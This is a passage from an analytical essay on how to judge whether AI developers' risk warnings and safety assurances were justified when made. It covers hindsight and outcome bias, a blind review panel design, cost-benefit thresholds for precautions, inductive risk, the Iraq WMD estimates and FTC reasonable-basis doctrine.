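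Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect size of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference in a preregistered replication of the same experiment with 431 Brazilians. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect size of only 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), may use the same data, since its title and result are so similar. Chen's team also repeated a related experiment on scientific findings, which seem more predictable to people who have already read them. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an effect size of 0.40 for that replication, from 608 people.

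Hindsight bias is therefore probably real on average but varies a good deal between settings. An evaluator can't assume that a particular group of reviewers does or doesn't have it, which is a reason to measure it.

The evidence for outcome bias has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran a preregistered version of the heart operation case online with 692 people, who each saw only one ending. The decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Among the 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the scores were still 1.71 and 0.96.

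Only 44 people said the outcome should not count. Most of the others thought it should, so by their own standards they weren't making a mistake when they counted it. An evaluator who recruits reviewers shouldn't assume they accept that a good decision can turn out badly. The evaluator has to state this in the instructions, although instructions alone won't remove the bias.

### Quiet months and single incidents

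With warnings, the bias can work in either direction. Suppose a developer warns that criminals will use its model to break into company networks, and well-informed people at the time would have put the chance at 10%. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If the same doubling applies here, an evaluator who learns that an attack followed will raise the odds of an attack from 1:9 to 2:9, and think the chance had been about 18%. An evaluator who learns that no attack followed will raise the odds of no attack from 9:1 to 18:1, and think the chance of an attack had been about 5%. Their estimates could therefore differ by a factor of more than three, even if they had the same file on the original warning. Fischhoff also found that unlikely outcomes shifted people's estimates the most, so one dramatic attack probably distorts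 judgement more than a quiet year.

Knowing the outcome would also change how the evaluators read the file. Suppose novices in the developer's trial got into two of ten test networks. Evaluators who knew that an attack had followed would see the two successes as an obvious warning, while evaluators who knew that a year had passed without one would take the eight failures as proof that the developer had exaggerated the risk.

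After a predicted disaster fails to happen, people may remember taking the warning less seriously than they did. A manga prophecy, based on its artist's dream, held that a major disaster would strike Japan on July 5, 2025. Sakakibara and Ozono (2026), in *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, surveyed 318 adults two days before the date and again five days after it had passed uneventfully. Average belief in the prophecy was 2.18 on a seven-point scale in the first survey, but people later recalled it as 1.89. They also remembered less anxiety, less stockpiling and fewer changes of plan than they had reported. The shifts were small, hardly anyone had believed strongly, and a manga prophecy is very different from a laboratory's test report. Still, people who took an AI developer's warning seriously could misremember in the same way, so a later claim that "everyone knew it was hype" needs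 support from something written at the time.

The people who had believed most in the prophecy instead accepted a wider range of dates as a fulfilment after July 5. Supporters of a failed warning may also be tempted to extend its deadline, which is another reason to agree on the wording beforehand.

A single incident can lead people to trust a forecaster too much. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them. Each red card won them $20 apiece. The classmate drew once from an ordinary deck, half red and half black, and once from a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. Switching from the mystery deck to the ordinary one makes sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but it makes less sense after a win. Yet when the classmate won and then switched, 13 students became more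 willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost and then switched, three became more willing and 12 less. People may likewise be more willing to believe a developer's next hunch after one has come true.

### When the outcome is still evidence

Evaluators should still make some use of the outcome. It is a rough clue to how careless a developer was, and it can lead evaluators to something the developer could have known.

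Suppose a developer gives an assurance that its model can't help anyone break into a network. Three months later, a teenager breaks into one using a simple request to the model. The evaluator tries the same request on a saved copy of the original version, and it works. The model therefore already had this weakness on the day of the assurance, and the developer could have discovered it in an afternoon. The weakness counts against the assurance, but it would count just as much if the evaluator had found it without any attack, so the damage the teenager did should not make the judgement any harsher.

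A technique that nobody had published by the day of the assurance wouldn't count against the developer. Even if the teenager's technique was already public, an evaluator should ask how many other tests looked equally worthwhile. A developer that could run only ten of fifty equally promising tests had a one in five chance of including any particular one. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor, as writing that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

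A period without reported misuse can also lead to useful facts. It might prompt another team to retest a model that its developer called dangerous, and the team might find that the original trial counted failed break-ins as successes. If the trial's own records show the error, the developer should have caught it. How much the lack of reports should lower estimates of future misuse is a separate question.

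People can also become more knowledgeable and more biased at the same time. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to repeat work by Groß and colleagues (2023), who found that people who learned new facts about a subject made better estimates about it but also remembered their old estimates as more accurate than they were. An expert who has followed AI closely since a warning may therefore understand the danger better than before but be a worse judge of how it looked when the warning was given.

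### Which remedies work

Telling people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy and one of the weakest. In half of the trials that Kamin and Rachlinski staged, the judge reminded participants that hindsight is 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events might have gone differently. Of those participants, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of the others. Fischhoff's review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski report that asking people to try harder, or rewarding them for unbiased answers, has failed too. A passage quoted in Conklin's *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (2022) describes attempts to remedy the effect of outcomes in audit lawsuits as "largely unsuccessful".

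Writing out how the opposite result could have happened is more promising. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the studies where thinking about alternatives helped, participants had to state reasons for other outcomes or list facts that supported them. Just asking people to imagine alternatives, as the judge did, wasn't enough. After a year without an attack, a reviewer would use only facts from the file to describe who might have misused the model, how, and which defences would have failed. After an attack, the reviewer would explain how the year could have passed without one. Even this only reduces the bias. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, although their average combines good methods with bad ones.

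The main reason to use only dated documents is that people remember badly, as the Nixon and Japanese studies show. Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) similarly advises people who review probation decisions to consider what was known at the time before giving feedback. There is less direct evidence that this reduces bias. In his review, Fischhoff says only that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work. A written record may not help much if nobody rereads it. Blank and colleagues asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed. According to Rubin, who writes a newsletter on research methods, the answers were unrelated to whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

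Dated documents can also mislead if someone selects them based on the known outcome. After an attack, it is easy to find the one memo that predicted it and overlook the thirty about other risks. The evaluator should therefore set a selection rule before searching, such as including every test report and risk memo from the six months before the claim.

Comments that critics and supporters made at the time are useful because people who know the outcome are poor at guessing what others thought before it, as Fischhoff's third experiment showed. If several security researchers asked in the week of an announcement why the developer hadn't compared its model with existing tools, the gap was visible then. If nobody raised it until a year later, the evaluator should be slower to call it obvious. But outside critics hadn't seen the developer's private results, so the developer still had to check for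 problems that no critic raised. A search done years later will tend to turn up the people who proved right, so it is better to read everything that a few chosen publications printed in the week of the announcement.

The order of reading may also matter. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who found that outcome bias shrank when people considered the intentions behind a decision before rating it. A reviewer could therefore read the developer's reasons and assess them in writing before learning anything about the result.

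Hiding the outcome from reviewers is the most thorough remedy. Kamin and Rachlinski thought it might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but that it would be very hard to arrange in court, where jurors can guess from the lawsuit that something went wrong. An evaluator has more freedom than a court to choose who reviews the case. People who assess drug trials or aircraft safety know how to weigh evidence and may not have followed the news about a particular model. They may also miss technical flaws, so they need a specialist who can answer factual questions from material that predates the claim. For the most famous warnings, it may be impossible to find qualified people who don't recognise the case.

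### A review with two groups

A review panel can combine these remedies and measure how much the outcome sways its members. It needs a compiler who takes no part in the verdict, a blind group of reviewers who don't know the outcome, and an informed group who do.

1. The compiler records the exact claim and assembles the file by a written rule. The file includes comments from critics and supporters but nothing dated after the claim. The compiler replaces the names of the developer and the model.
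2. The compiler mixes this file with files from other cases, some of which ended in harm and some of which didn't. Otherwise reviewers may assume the worst, because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well.
3. The compiler assigns reviewers to the groups at random. Both groups get the same file, but the informed group's copy has one extra sentence saying what happened, with an instruction to ignore it.
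4. Each reviewer works alone, estimates how likely the harm was on the evidence in the file, and writes out how it could have happened and how it could have failed to happen. The reviewer then scores from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported the claim, says whether the claim was justified, and notes whether the case was recognisable. The compiler sets aside answers from blind reviewers who recognised it.
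5. After the blind reviewers have handed in their answers, they learn the outcome. They can't change their scores, but they can point to facts that existed on the date of the claim and that the file left out. If the compiler confirms an important omission, new reviewers judge a corrected file.

In this invented example, a developer warned that novices could use its model to break into company networks, and two years passed without incident. Sixty reviewers, none of whom recognised the case, gave these results.

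| | Blind group (30) | Informed group (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of such break-ins within two years | 20% | 11% |
| Average score for how well the evidence supported the warning | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Reviewers who called the warning justified | 21 | 12 |

The panel uses the blind group's judgement as its verdict. That group found that the evidence supported the warning fairly well, and 21 of its 30 reviewers thought the warning was justified. Averaging the two groups' judgements would bring back some of the bias that the panel set out to remove.

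The gap of 1.8 points estimates how much knowing about the quiet years lowered the scores. If the standard deviation in each group was 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.8 to 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The informed group also gave a lower probability of break-ins, which suggests hindsight bias. If the two groups had given the same probability but different scores, outcome bias would be the better explanation.

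A smaller panel would have trouble measuring the gap. With six reviewers in each group, the interval around the same 1.8 points would run from about −0.8 to 4.4, which is compatible with no bias. A panel would need about 100 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.39 in Guilbault's analysis. A small panel that finds no gap therefore can't conclude that its informed members were unbiased, but it can still use the blind group's verdict.

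Critics can also be right about a warning even when the outcome has swayed them. If the blind group had scored this warning at 3 and the informed group at 1.5, knowing that no attack had followed would have made the warning look worse, but it would have been poorly supported anyway. If an attack had followed and the informed group had scored the warning at 8 against the blind group's 3, knowing about the attack would have made a hunch look well supported.

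The gap can't reveal bias in the choice of documents, because both groups read the same file. Before the review starts, the compiler should therefore publish the rule for selecting documents and let one critic and one supporter of the developer each propose documents from before the claim that the rule missed.

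## Telling reasonable caution from overstatement

A reviewer who has the exact claim and dated evidence still has to decide how much evidence was enough. The email developer's case showed that a short delay needs less evidence than an announcement. If a developer sees a 5% chance of serious misuse but announces that criminals will misuse its model, it is claiming something that is probably false by its own estimate.

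People often guard against dangers they don't expect, as when a homeowner buys fire insurance without believing the house will burn down. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, found the same pattern in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry although he isn't sure it leads to knowledge. With values that Jeffrey made up for amusement, inquiry is worth the effort even if the chance of success is one in a thousand. He pointed out that such an argument supports a commitment to a line of action. It doesn't require anyone to accept that the inquiry will succeed.

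### When a precaution pays

Suppose that a harm would cause a loss *L* and has a probability *p*. A precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the loss. The developer pays *C* whatever happens and saves *rL* only if the harm would have occurred, so the average saving is *p* × *rL*. The precaution pays when that saving is larger than *C*, which means when

> *p* > *C* / (*rL*)

If a precaution costs $2 million and would halve a $100 million loss, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. At 10%, the developer spends $2 million to save an average of $5 million. At 3%, it would save an average of only $1.5 million, less than the precaution costs. A developer that takes the precaution at 5% is acting sensibly, even though 19 times out of 20 there would have been no harm to prevent.

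The loss has to include harm to everyone. A developer that counts only the $10 million it would bear itself, out of the $100 million, will calculate a threshold of 40% and take far too few precautions.

The fraction *r* is easy to overestimate, because withholding a model prevents little harm if a rival will sell a similar one next week. If withholding removes only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises from 4% to 20%. The marginal-risk framework's comparison with existing tools therefore matters for the release decision as well as for the warning.

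A stronger precaution also has to be worth its extra cost. Suppose withholding the model entirely would cost $10 million and remove 80% of the loss. Withholding is better than doing nothing if the probability of the loss is above 12.5%. But it costs $8 million more than the $2 million precaution and removes only another $30 million of the loss, so it is the better of the two only if the probability is above about 27%. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the evidence supported the particular measure the developer chose.

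### Waiting for better evidence

The formula assumes that the developer must decide now. If the developer can learn more first, a smaller probability of harm can justify a delay. Suppose the chance of harm is 3%, just below the threshold, and a month-long trial costing $0.5 million would reliably show whether the harm will occur. Releasing the model without the precaution loses $3 million on average. Running the trial costs $0.5 million, and in the 3% of cases where it reveals danger, the developer also pays $2 million for the precaution and suffers the remaining $50 million of harm. The average loss is then 0.5 + 0.03 × 52, or about $2.1 million, so the trial is worth running.

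With these numbers, the trial is better than an immediate release whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. If the trial would detect a real danger only 60% of the time, and never raised a false alarm, the threshold would be about 1.7%. A delay without a trial would not have this benefit, so an evaluator should check what the developer did with the time.

The threshold also depends on whether the company can reverse a release. A company that runs its model as an online service can cut off access when misuse appears. If that would limit the loss to $20 million, the $2 million precaution is worth its cost only when the chance of that loss is above 20%. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so the full $100 million is at stake and the threshold stays at 4%.

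Waiting can do permanent damage too. If hospitals could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, a month's delay may let criminals find them first. If this raises the cost of the precaution to $5 million, the threshold becomes 10%.

### When nobody knows how large the harm is

All these calculations depend on an estimate of the loss, which for some AI risks is little more than a guess. The threshold changes with that estimate. In this table, the precaution still costs $2 million and removes half the loss.

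| Loss if the harm occurs | Probability above which the precaution pays |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 40% |
| $100 million | 4% |
| $1 billion | 0.4% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0004% |

A $4 million precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss times its size exceeds $4 million. At a 5% probability, a $1 billion loss would justify the precaution but a $10 million loss wouldn't, so the formula can't settle the question if the loss could be anywhere in that range. For a trillion-dollar loss, the precaution is justified at any probability above four in a million, and no test of a new model can distinguish four in a million from four in ten million. If the loss has no upper limit, any probability above zero justifies any expense. This is the reasoning of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely God's existence is. The same reasoning supports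 releasing the model equally well, since a developer can always imagine an unlimited disaster that only its release would prevent.

Another approach, called minimax, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. In the running example, the worst case is a loss of $52 million with the precaution and $100 million without it, so following minimax means taking the precaution even if the chance of harm is one in a billion. Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism, because anyone who follows it acts as though nature were trying to hurt them as much as possible. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise but thought nobody had explained when. His criticism is weaker when the risk is misuse, because criminals do look for weak points, though they have limited time and money and will often settle for an easier crime.

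When a developer is guessing at the size of a loss, the safest choices are precautions that cost little, that it can undo, and that produce evidence about how large the harm would be. A trial can have all three features. The developer should also tell the public that it is guessing, since people can otherwise mistake a frightening figure for a finding.

### How the stakes affect the evidence a claim needs

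High stakes can justify acting on weak evidence, but philosophers have long disputed whether they can also justify *asserting* something on weak evidence. The dispute is about *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid weighing the stakes. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, scientists should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

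The claim about the drug is an assurance, and Rudner's argument clearly raises the standard for assurances about dangerous products. It also seems to lower the standard for warnings, since missing a real danger is often worse than raising a false alarm. Taken to the extreme, the argument would let a developer assert almost anything if the danger was terrible enough.

Jeffrey objected that different people use the same claim to make different decisions. A scientist may be confident enough that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus to let a vet give it to pet monkeys, but not to let a doctor give it to children. If the scientist declares the batch acceptable or unacceptable, either the vet or the doctor gets bad advice. If the scientist reports a probability, each can apply their own threshold.

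Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has judged that the evidence for that number is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view.

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* how judgements about the stakes can enter before anyone calculates a probability. She examined a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of rat liver, first for the US Environmental Protection Agency and then for the paper industry, and the three examinations produced different tumor counts. The seven pathologists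 in the industry review couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer may lead regulators to set needlessly strict rules, while one who counts none may leave the public exposed. Reporting a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because the probability is calculated from the counts. Douglas concluded that scientists should weigh the consequences of error when they make such choices, but she insisted that wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. Hoyningen-Huene (2023) argues in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* that judgements about inductive risk don't lower the evidential thresholds that scientific objectivity requires.

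AI developers face borderline cases too. Suppose novices using a model make 40 attempts to break into test networks. Six clearly succeed, and ten more get partway in. The success rate is 15% if partial successes don't count and 40% if they do. A developer worried about missing a danger has good reason to look at the higher figure, but it should publish both and explain the difference. If it publishes only the 40%, a hospital that reads the report will add its own margin of safety to a figure that already includes the developer's.

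A developer can reasonably let the stakes affect what it tests, how it treats borderline results, how soon it speaks and what it does, but not the probability it gives the public. If it thinks the chance of misuse is 5%, it can call 5% alarming and explain why, but it shouldn't say 20% to make people pay attention. It can also make a weaker claim that needs less evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that a new model had reached a dangerous level of capability. That claim needed much less support than a claim that the model had reached that level.

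### Five signs of overstatement

An *overstatement* is a claim expressed with more certainty, severity or scope than its evidence supported. An evaluator can look for five signs of it.

1. **Confidence beyond the evidence.** The evaluator writes the strongest sentence that the dated file would support and compares it with what the developer wrote. If novices got into two of ten poorly protected test networks, "novices can now break into companies" goes too far.
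2. **The worst case presented as the expected case.** A developer may think that misuse would probably cost $1 million but could cost $1 billion. If the announcement mentions only the billion, readers will take it as the forecast.
3. **No comparison with existing tools.** A claim that a model "gives criminals the power" to do something implies that they lacked it before.
4. **Omitted limitations.** An omission matters if it would have changed how seriously a reasonable reader took the claim. A developer can leave out minor technical details, but it can't leave out that its testers had switched off the network's defenses.
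5. **A misleading headline left uncorrected.** Developers can't chase every exaggeration in the press. But if a developer knows that most people have heard a stronger claim than the one it made, and it could easily correct the mistake, its silence counts against it. Repeating the stronger version is worse.

These signs also apply, in reverse, to assurances. A developer can present the best case as the expected case, or treat a small trial that found no danger as proof that there is none. Douglas noted that the Dow study, with 50 rats at each dose, could not have detected an extra cancer in one rat in a hundred. A trial with 50 novices would have much the same trouble detecting a danger that rare.

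### The estimates of Iraqi weapons

American and British claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion are a good case for trying these tests, because official inquiries later examined the evidence behind them. The American inquiry was a presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *WMD intelligence report* (2005), it said the US government had asserted that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and had stockpiled chemical weapons and was producing more. Searches after the invasion found no such programs. The Belfer Center's *Iraq WMD Commission* reports that the commission concluded the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements.

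The agencies' conclusion could be reasonable even though it was wrong. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) argues that it was the most plausible reading of the evidence. Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran and had pursued other weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. He still had money, skilled technicians and strong reasons to rebuild his weapons programs, and he obstructed inspectors as if he had something to hide. The truth looked much less likely at the time. Saddam seems to have been bluffing, partly to deter Iran, and his scientists couldn't account for missing anthrax because they were afraid to tell him they had dumped it near one of his palaces.

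Jervis thinks careful analysts should still have concluded that Saddam seemed to be pursuing all these kinds of weapons and probably had some. But they should have said so with much less certainty, explained their reasoning and stressed how little direct evidence they had. This gives an evaluator the strongest claim the evidence would support, and the US government asserted much more.

The most serious failure was on the first test, confidence. British intelligence had five human sources, none of whom claimed firsthand knowledge of the programs. The American claim that Iraq could make dried biological agents, which are easier to spread, relied on one source. Some of the officials who checked Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations didn't know this. The Silberman-Robb commission, quoted by Drumheller and Monaghan, criticized the agencies for not making clear how much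 of their analysis rested on assumptions.

The analysts' assumption that Iraq was hiding its weapons programs was almost impossible to test, because they treated the failure to find anything as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them. A CIA memo cited years of fruitless searches for biological weapons facilities as evidence that they were "well hidden". Jervis accepts that it was reasonable to suspect deception, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before. The mistake was to treat the suspicion as fact and never ask what the evidence would look like if there were nothing to find.

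Political leaders did worse than analysts on the second test because they presented the worst case as the expected one. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, writes that neither the American nor the British government expected Saddam to give weapons to terrorists soon, though both worried that he might eventually. He thinks leaders misled the public about how soon the danger might arrive but sincerely believed in the danger itself. A distant, unlikely disaster can justify precautions, but people will tolerate much more drastic ones if they think it is near.

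The third test, which concerns what a new tool added, needs adapting here because the question was what Iraq was doing. The closest equivalent is a comparison with an innocent explanation. Iraq had bought aluminum tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium, but experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were for artillery rockets modelled on an Italian design. US Army specialists missed that design and called the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which left the doubters without a convincing alternative. According to *Why Intelligence Fails*, analysts also did not clearly separate the claim that Iraq could use the tubes for enrichment from the claim that it had bought them for this purpose. The evidence for the first claim was weak, and there was even less support for the second.

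The British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave the clearest example of omitting a limitation when he publicized intelligence that Iraq could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes of an order. He left the impression that these weapons could reach the whole region, but the intelligence concerned short-range battlefield weapons, which would mainly have been useful for defending Iraq against a sudden attack. Lord Butler's official review concluded in 2004 that the government's public dossier should not have included the claim without explaining what it was believed to refer to.

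On the fifth test, Jervis describes a false story that nobody corrected. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995 and told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programs were moribund. The public heard that he had said the programs were continuing, which became a major reason for many outside observers to believe in them. Jervis couldn't establish who had spread the false version. Some officials also wrote misleading headlines. AP's *Panel agencies dead wrong on Iraq* (2005) quotes a criticism that briefings had overstated the case through "attention-grabbing headlines" and by repeating questionable data.

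### Which of the errors were reasonable

Given the evidence at the time, it was reasonable to suspect Iraq of having weapons and of deception, but not to hide how weak the evidence was. The agencies also should have reconsidered their estimates after United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002, found nothing at a supposedly important biological weapons site, and saw the aluminum tubes being made into rockets, but they didn't revise them. Jervis suspects that analysts had realized the war would happen anyway and stopped looking hard at the evidence.

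The writer Thomas Powers judged the agencies more harshly. In a 2010 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he argued that the CIA had given the White House the frightening estimate it needed to persuade Congress. Jervis replied that the agencies had resisted pressure to link Saddam to al-Qaeda, which would be strange if they simply wrote what the White House wanted. He added that even countries opposed to the war had reached similar conclusions about the weapons. Powers disputed this and noted that Germany had warned the CIA about Curveball, the source of much of the information on biological weapons. The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted evidence, but according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

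Powers and Jervis mainly disagree about why the estimate was overstated. Powers called the evidence sparse and inconclusive and objected to the CIA's claim of "high confidence", and Jervis thought the estimate should have expressed much less certainty. An evaluator can therefore find that the estimate was overstated without deciding who was right about the motive.

Accounts also differ on when the problem began. Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that unclassified American assessments had been fairly reasonable until the October 2002 estimate. Jervis sees a smaller change and attributes it mostly to new but mistaken reports from the field, some of which arrived before there was much political pressure. If he is right, analysts were responding to evidence, even if they trusted it too much.

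The outcome made all these faults easier to notice. The agencies' claim would have been just as overstated if Saddam had had active weapons programs, but Jervis writes that few people would then have cared that the agencies had expressed too much certainty.

Leaders also had to decide what a reasonable suspicion justified doing. Wolf, in *Looking Backward and Forward*, asks whether the war should have waited for more conclusive evidence, and describes the risks of acting on weapons that didn't exist and of failing to act on real ones. Even a modest chance of hidden weapons justified inspections, which cost little compared with a war and could produce evidence. An invasion was expensive and irreversible, so it needed a much higher probability, a much larger loss to prevent, or both. Jervis doubts that more inspections could ever have proved that Iraq had disarmed. They could still have changed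 the estimated probability that it had weapons, as the discovery about the tubes should have done.

### False alarms and silence

Iraq is also an example of the swing from missed threats to false alarms that Tetlock and Mellers described. After the 1991 war, American intelligence discovered it had badly underestimated Saddam's weapons programs. Jervis thinks this made analysts determined not to miss anything again, so they read too much into what they saw. The false alarm that followed also did harm, because the dossiers the governments published discredited intelligence with the public.

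Tornado warnings provide better evidence on whether false alarms make people stop listening, because forecasters issue so many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%. The data didn't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, so some other difference between the areas might explain part of the effect.

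In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim and colleagues (2019) asked people directly whether they would take shelter after a warning, in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict their answers, and residents generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. But people may not do what they said in a survey when a siren sounds. Together, the two studies suggest that warning fatigue is a real possibility, but they don't show that each false alarm does much harm.

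Either result is harder to apply to AI. A tornado warning covers a small area for less than an hour, and people soon see whether a tornado came. AI warnings are rare and often vague about timing, and acting on them is usually up to governments or companies. People may also treat all AI companies as one source, so that one developer's exaggeration damages another's credibility.

Warning fatigue is a reason to be selective about warnings, but a weak reason to withhold a serious one. An evaluator can account for it by adding the loss of trust to the cost of warning the public. If a warning costs $2 million and would halve a $100 million loss, it is worth issuing when the chance of harm is above 4%. If the loss of trust costs another $1 million, that threshold rises to 6%. At a 10% chance of harm, staying silent would avoid $3 million in costs but give up an average saving of $5 million.

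Stating the odds may reduce the damage from false alarms. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. A developer that announces a 10% chance of harm also tells people that the harm probably won't happen, so they have less reason to feel deceived if it doesn't.

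### Commercial motive

Critics said that Anthropic's 2026 warning about Mythos was marketing. When people have only a developer's word for a warning, they should give it less weight if the developer has a commercial motive for making it.

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A developer with nothing to gain would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't. Its warning is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to 50%. A developer that profits from alarming people would also issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous, but 45% of the time if it weren't. Its warning is only twice as likely if the model is dangerous, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

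The motive makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the danger is still more likely than it seemed before the warning. A warning would count against the danger only if the developer were more likely to give one about a harmless model than about a dangerous one. If the developer publishes a trial that others can repeat, people can judge the trial itself, and the developer's motive matters much less. The developer may still publish only the trials that suit it, or resolve borderline results in its own favor, as pathologists could with the dioxin slides.

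Looking for motives is also a poor substitute for checking evidence. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that supplied stories about Iraqi weapons, wanted people to believe Saddam was building them. According to *Why Intelligence Fails*, intelligence agencies saw this motive and discounted the group's sources, although the vice president's office and the media didn't. The agencies still accepted the informant Curveball's invented account of mobile laboratories. His German handlers had allowed the Americans only one meeting with him, and American interest in his information may have given the handlers a reason not to question it too closely.

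A developer that loses months of revenue by delaying a release gives better evidence that it believes its own warning than one that issues a warning and releases the model the same day. The delay doesn't show that the developer is right, and a short delay may cost less than the publicity is worth.

Critics of a warning also have interests. A rival may want to sell a similar model without restrictions, a security firm may not want customers to think its products are obsolete, and a commentator may have built an audience by calling AI overrated. Critics who sell protection against the danger, or raise money to campaign about it, have reasons to call a warning too mild. An evaluator should discount all these critics' unsupported opinions just as they would the developer's, and give full weight to any error the critics find that others can check.

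## What the law requires a developer to know before it speaks

Companies profited from unsupported claims long before AI, and several American laws address this with rules that depend on what a company knew when it made a claim. An evaluator considers much the same thing when judging whether a safety claim was justified at the time. The most direct of these rules comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

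### The sunburn advertisement

The FTC announced its rule in July 1972, in a case about Pfizer's sunburn treatment Un-Burn. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 article in the Duke Law Journal, describes a television advertisement in which a model applied the product and said that it anesthetized nerves and relieved pain fast. Pfizer had checked that Un-Burn was safe for people, but it hadn't tested the product's pain relief on people before the campaign. It relied mainly on guinea pig injections and on doctors' use of the ingredients on sunburn for at least fifty years.

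In its case against Pfizer, the FTC held that advertising a product without a reasonable basis for the claim is unfair to consumers, even if the claim is true. Pfizer didn't need well-controlled scientific trials to meet this standard. A person who buys an untested product takes the risk that it will fail, and the FTC thought the manufacturer should bear that risk by checking first. It nevertheless dismissed the complaint.

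In a later policy statement, the FTC (1984) confirmed that a company must "possess and rely upon a reasonable basis" for any objective claim before publishing it. A good test report that nobody consulted before the campaign would not be enough. If a company writes "tests prove" in an advertisement, it must have tests that prove the claim. It also needs support for any claim the advertisement implies under a reasonable interpretation.

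### The six factors, applied to a chatbot

How much evidence counts as a reasonable basis depends on the case. Hobbs, a lawyer who helped to draft the Pfizer opinion, called its criteria a sliding scale. The 1984 statement lists six factors. (The 1972 opinion had a slightly different list, which included how heavily consumers were likely to rely on the claim.)

Suppose a developer advertises its chatbot as "safe for checking whether you can take two medicines together". Before the campaign, its staff asked the chatbot 60 questions, and a pharmacist found no dangerous answers.

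1. *The type of claim.* This is a claim about safety, which generally needs stronger support than a claim that a product works well.
2. *The product.* Arnold & Porter (2011), a law firm, gives foods, drugs and potentially hazardous consumer products as examples of types that matter here. A chatbot isn't a drug, but people would use this one to decide which drugs to take.
3. *The consequences of a false claim.* A user who trusts a wrong answer could die, and most users couldn't spot the mistake.
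4. *The benefits of a truthful claim.* Someone who can't reach a pharmacist at night would benefit from knowing about a chatbot that works. If the FTC demanded so much proof that nobody could advertise a good one, that person would lose out. This factor favors accepting less evidence.
5. *The cost of getting evidence.* The developer could ask 3,000 questions with known answers and pay pharmacists to mark the results for perhaps $50,000, which is little for a company with a national advertising campaign.
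6. *The amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable.* Pharmacists would probably want the test to include the most dangerous combinations, misspelled drug names and questions from real patients.

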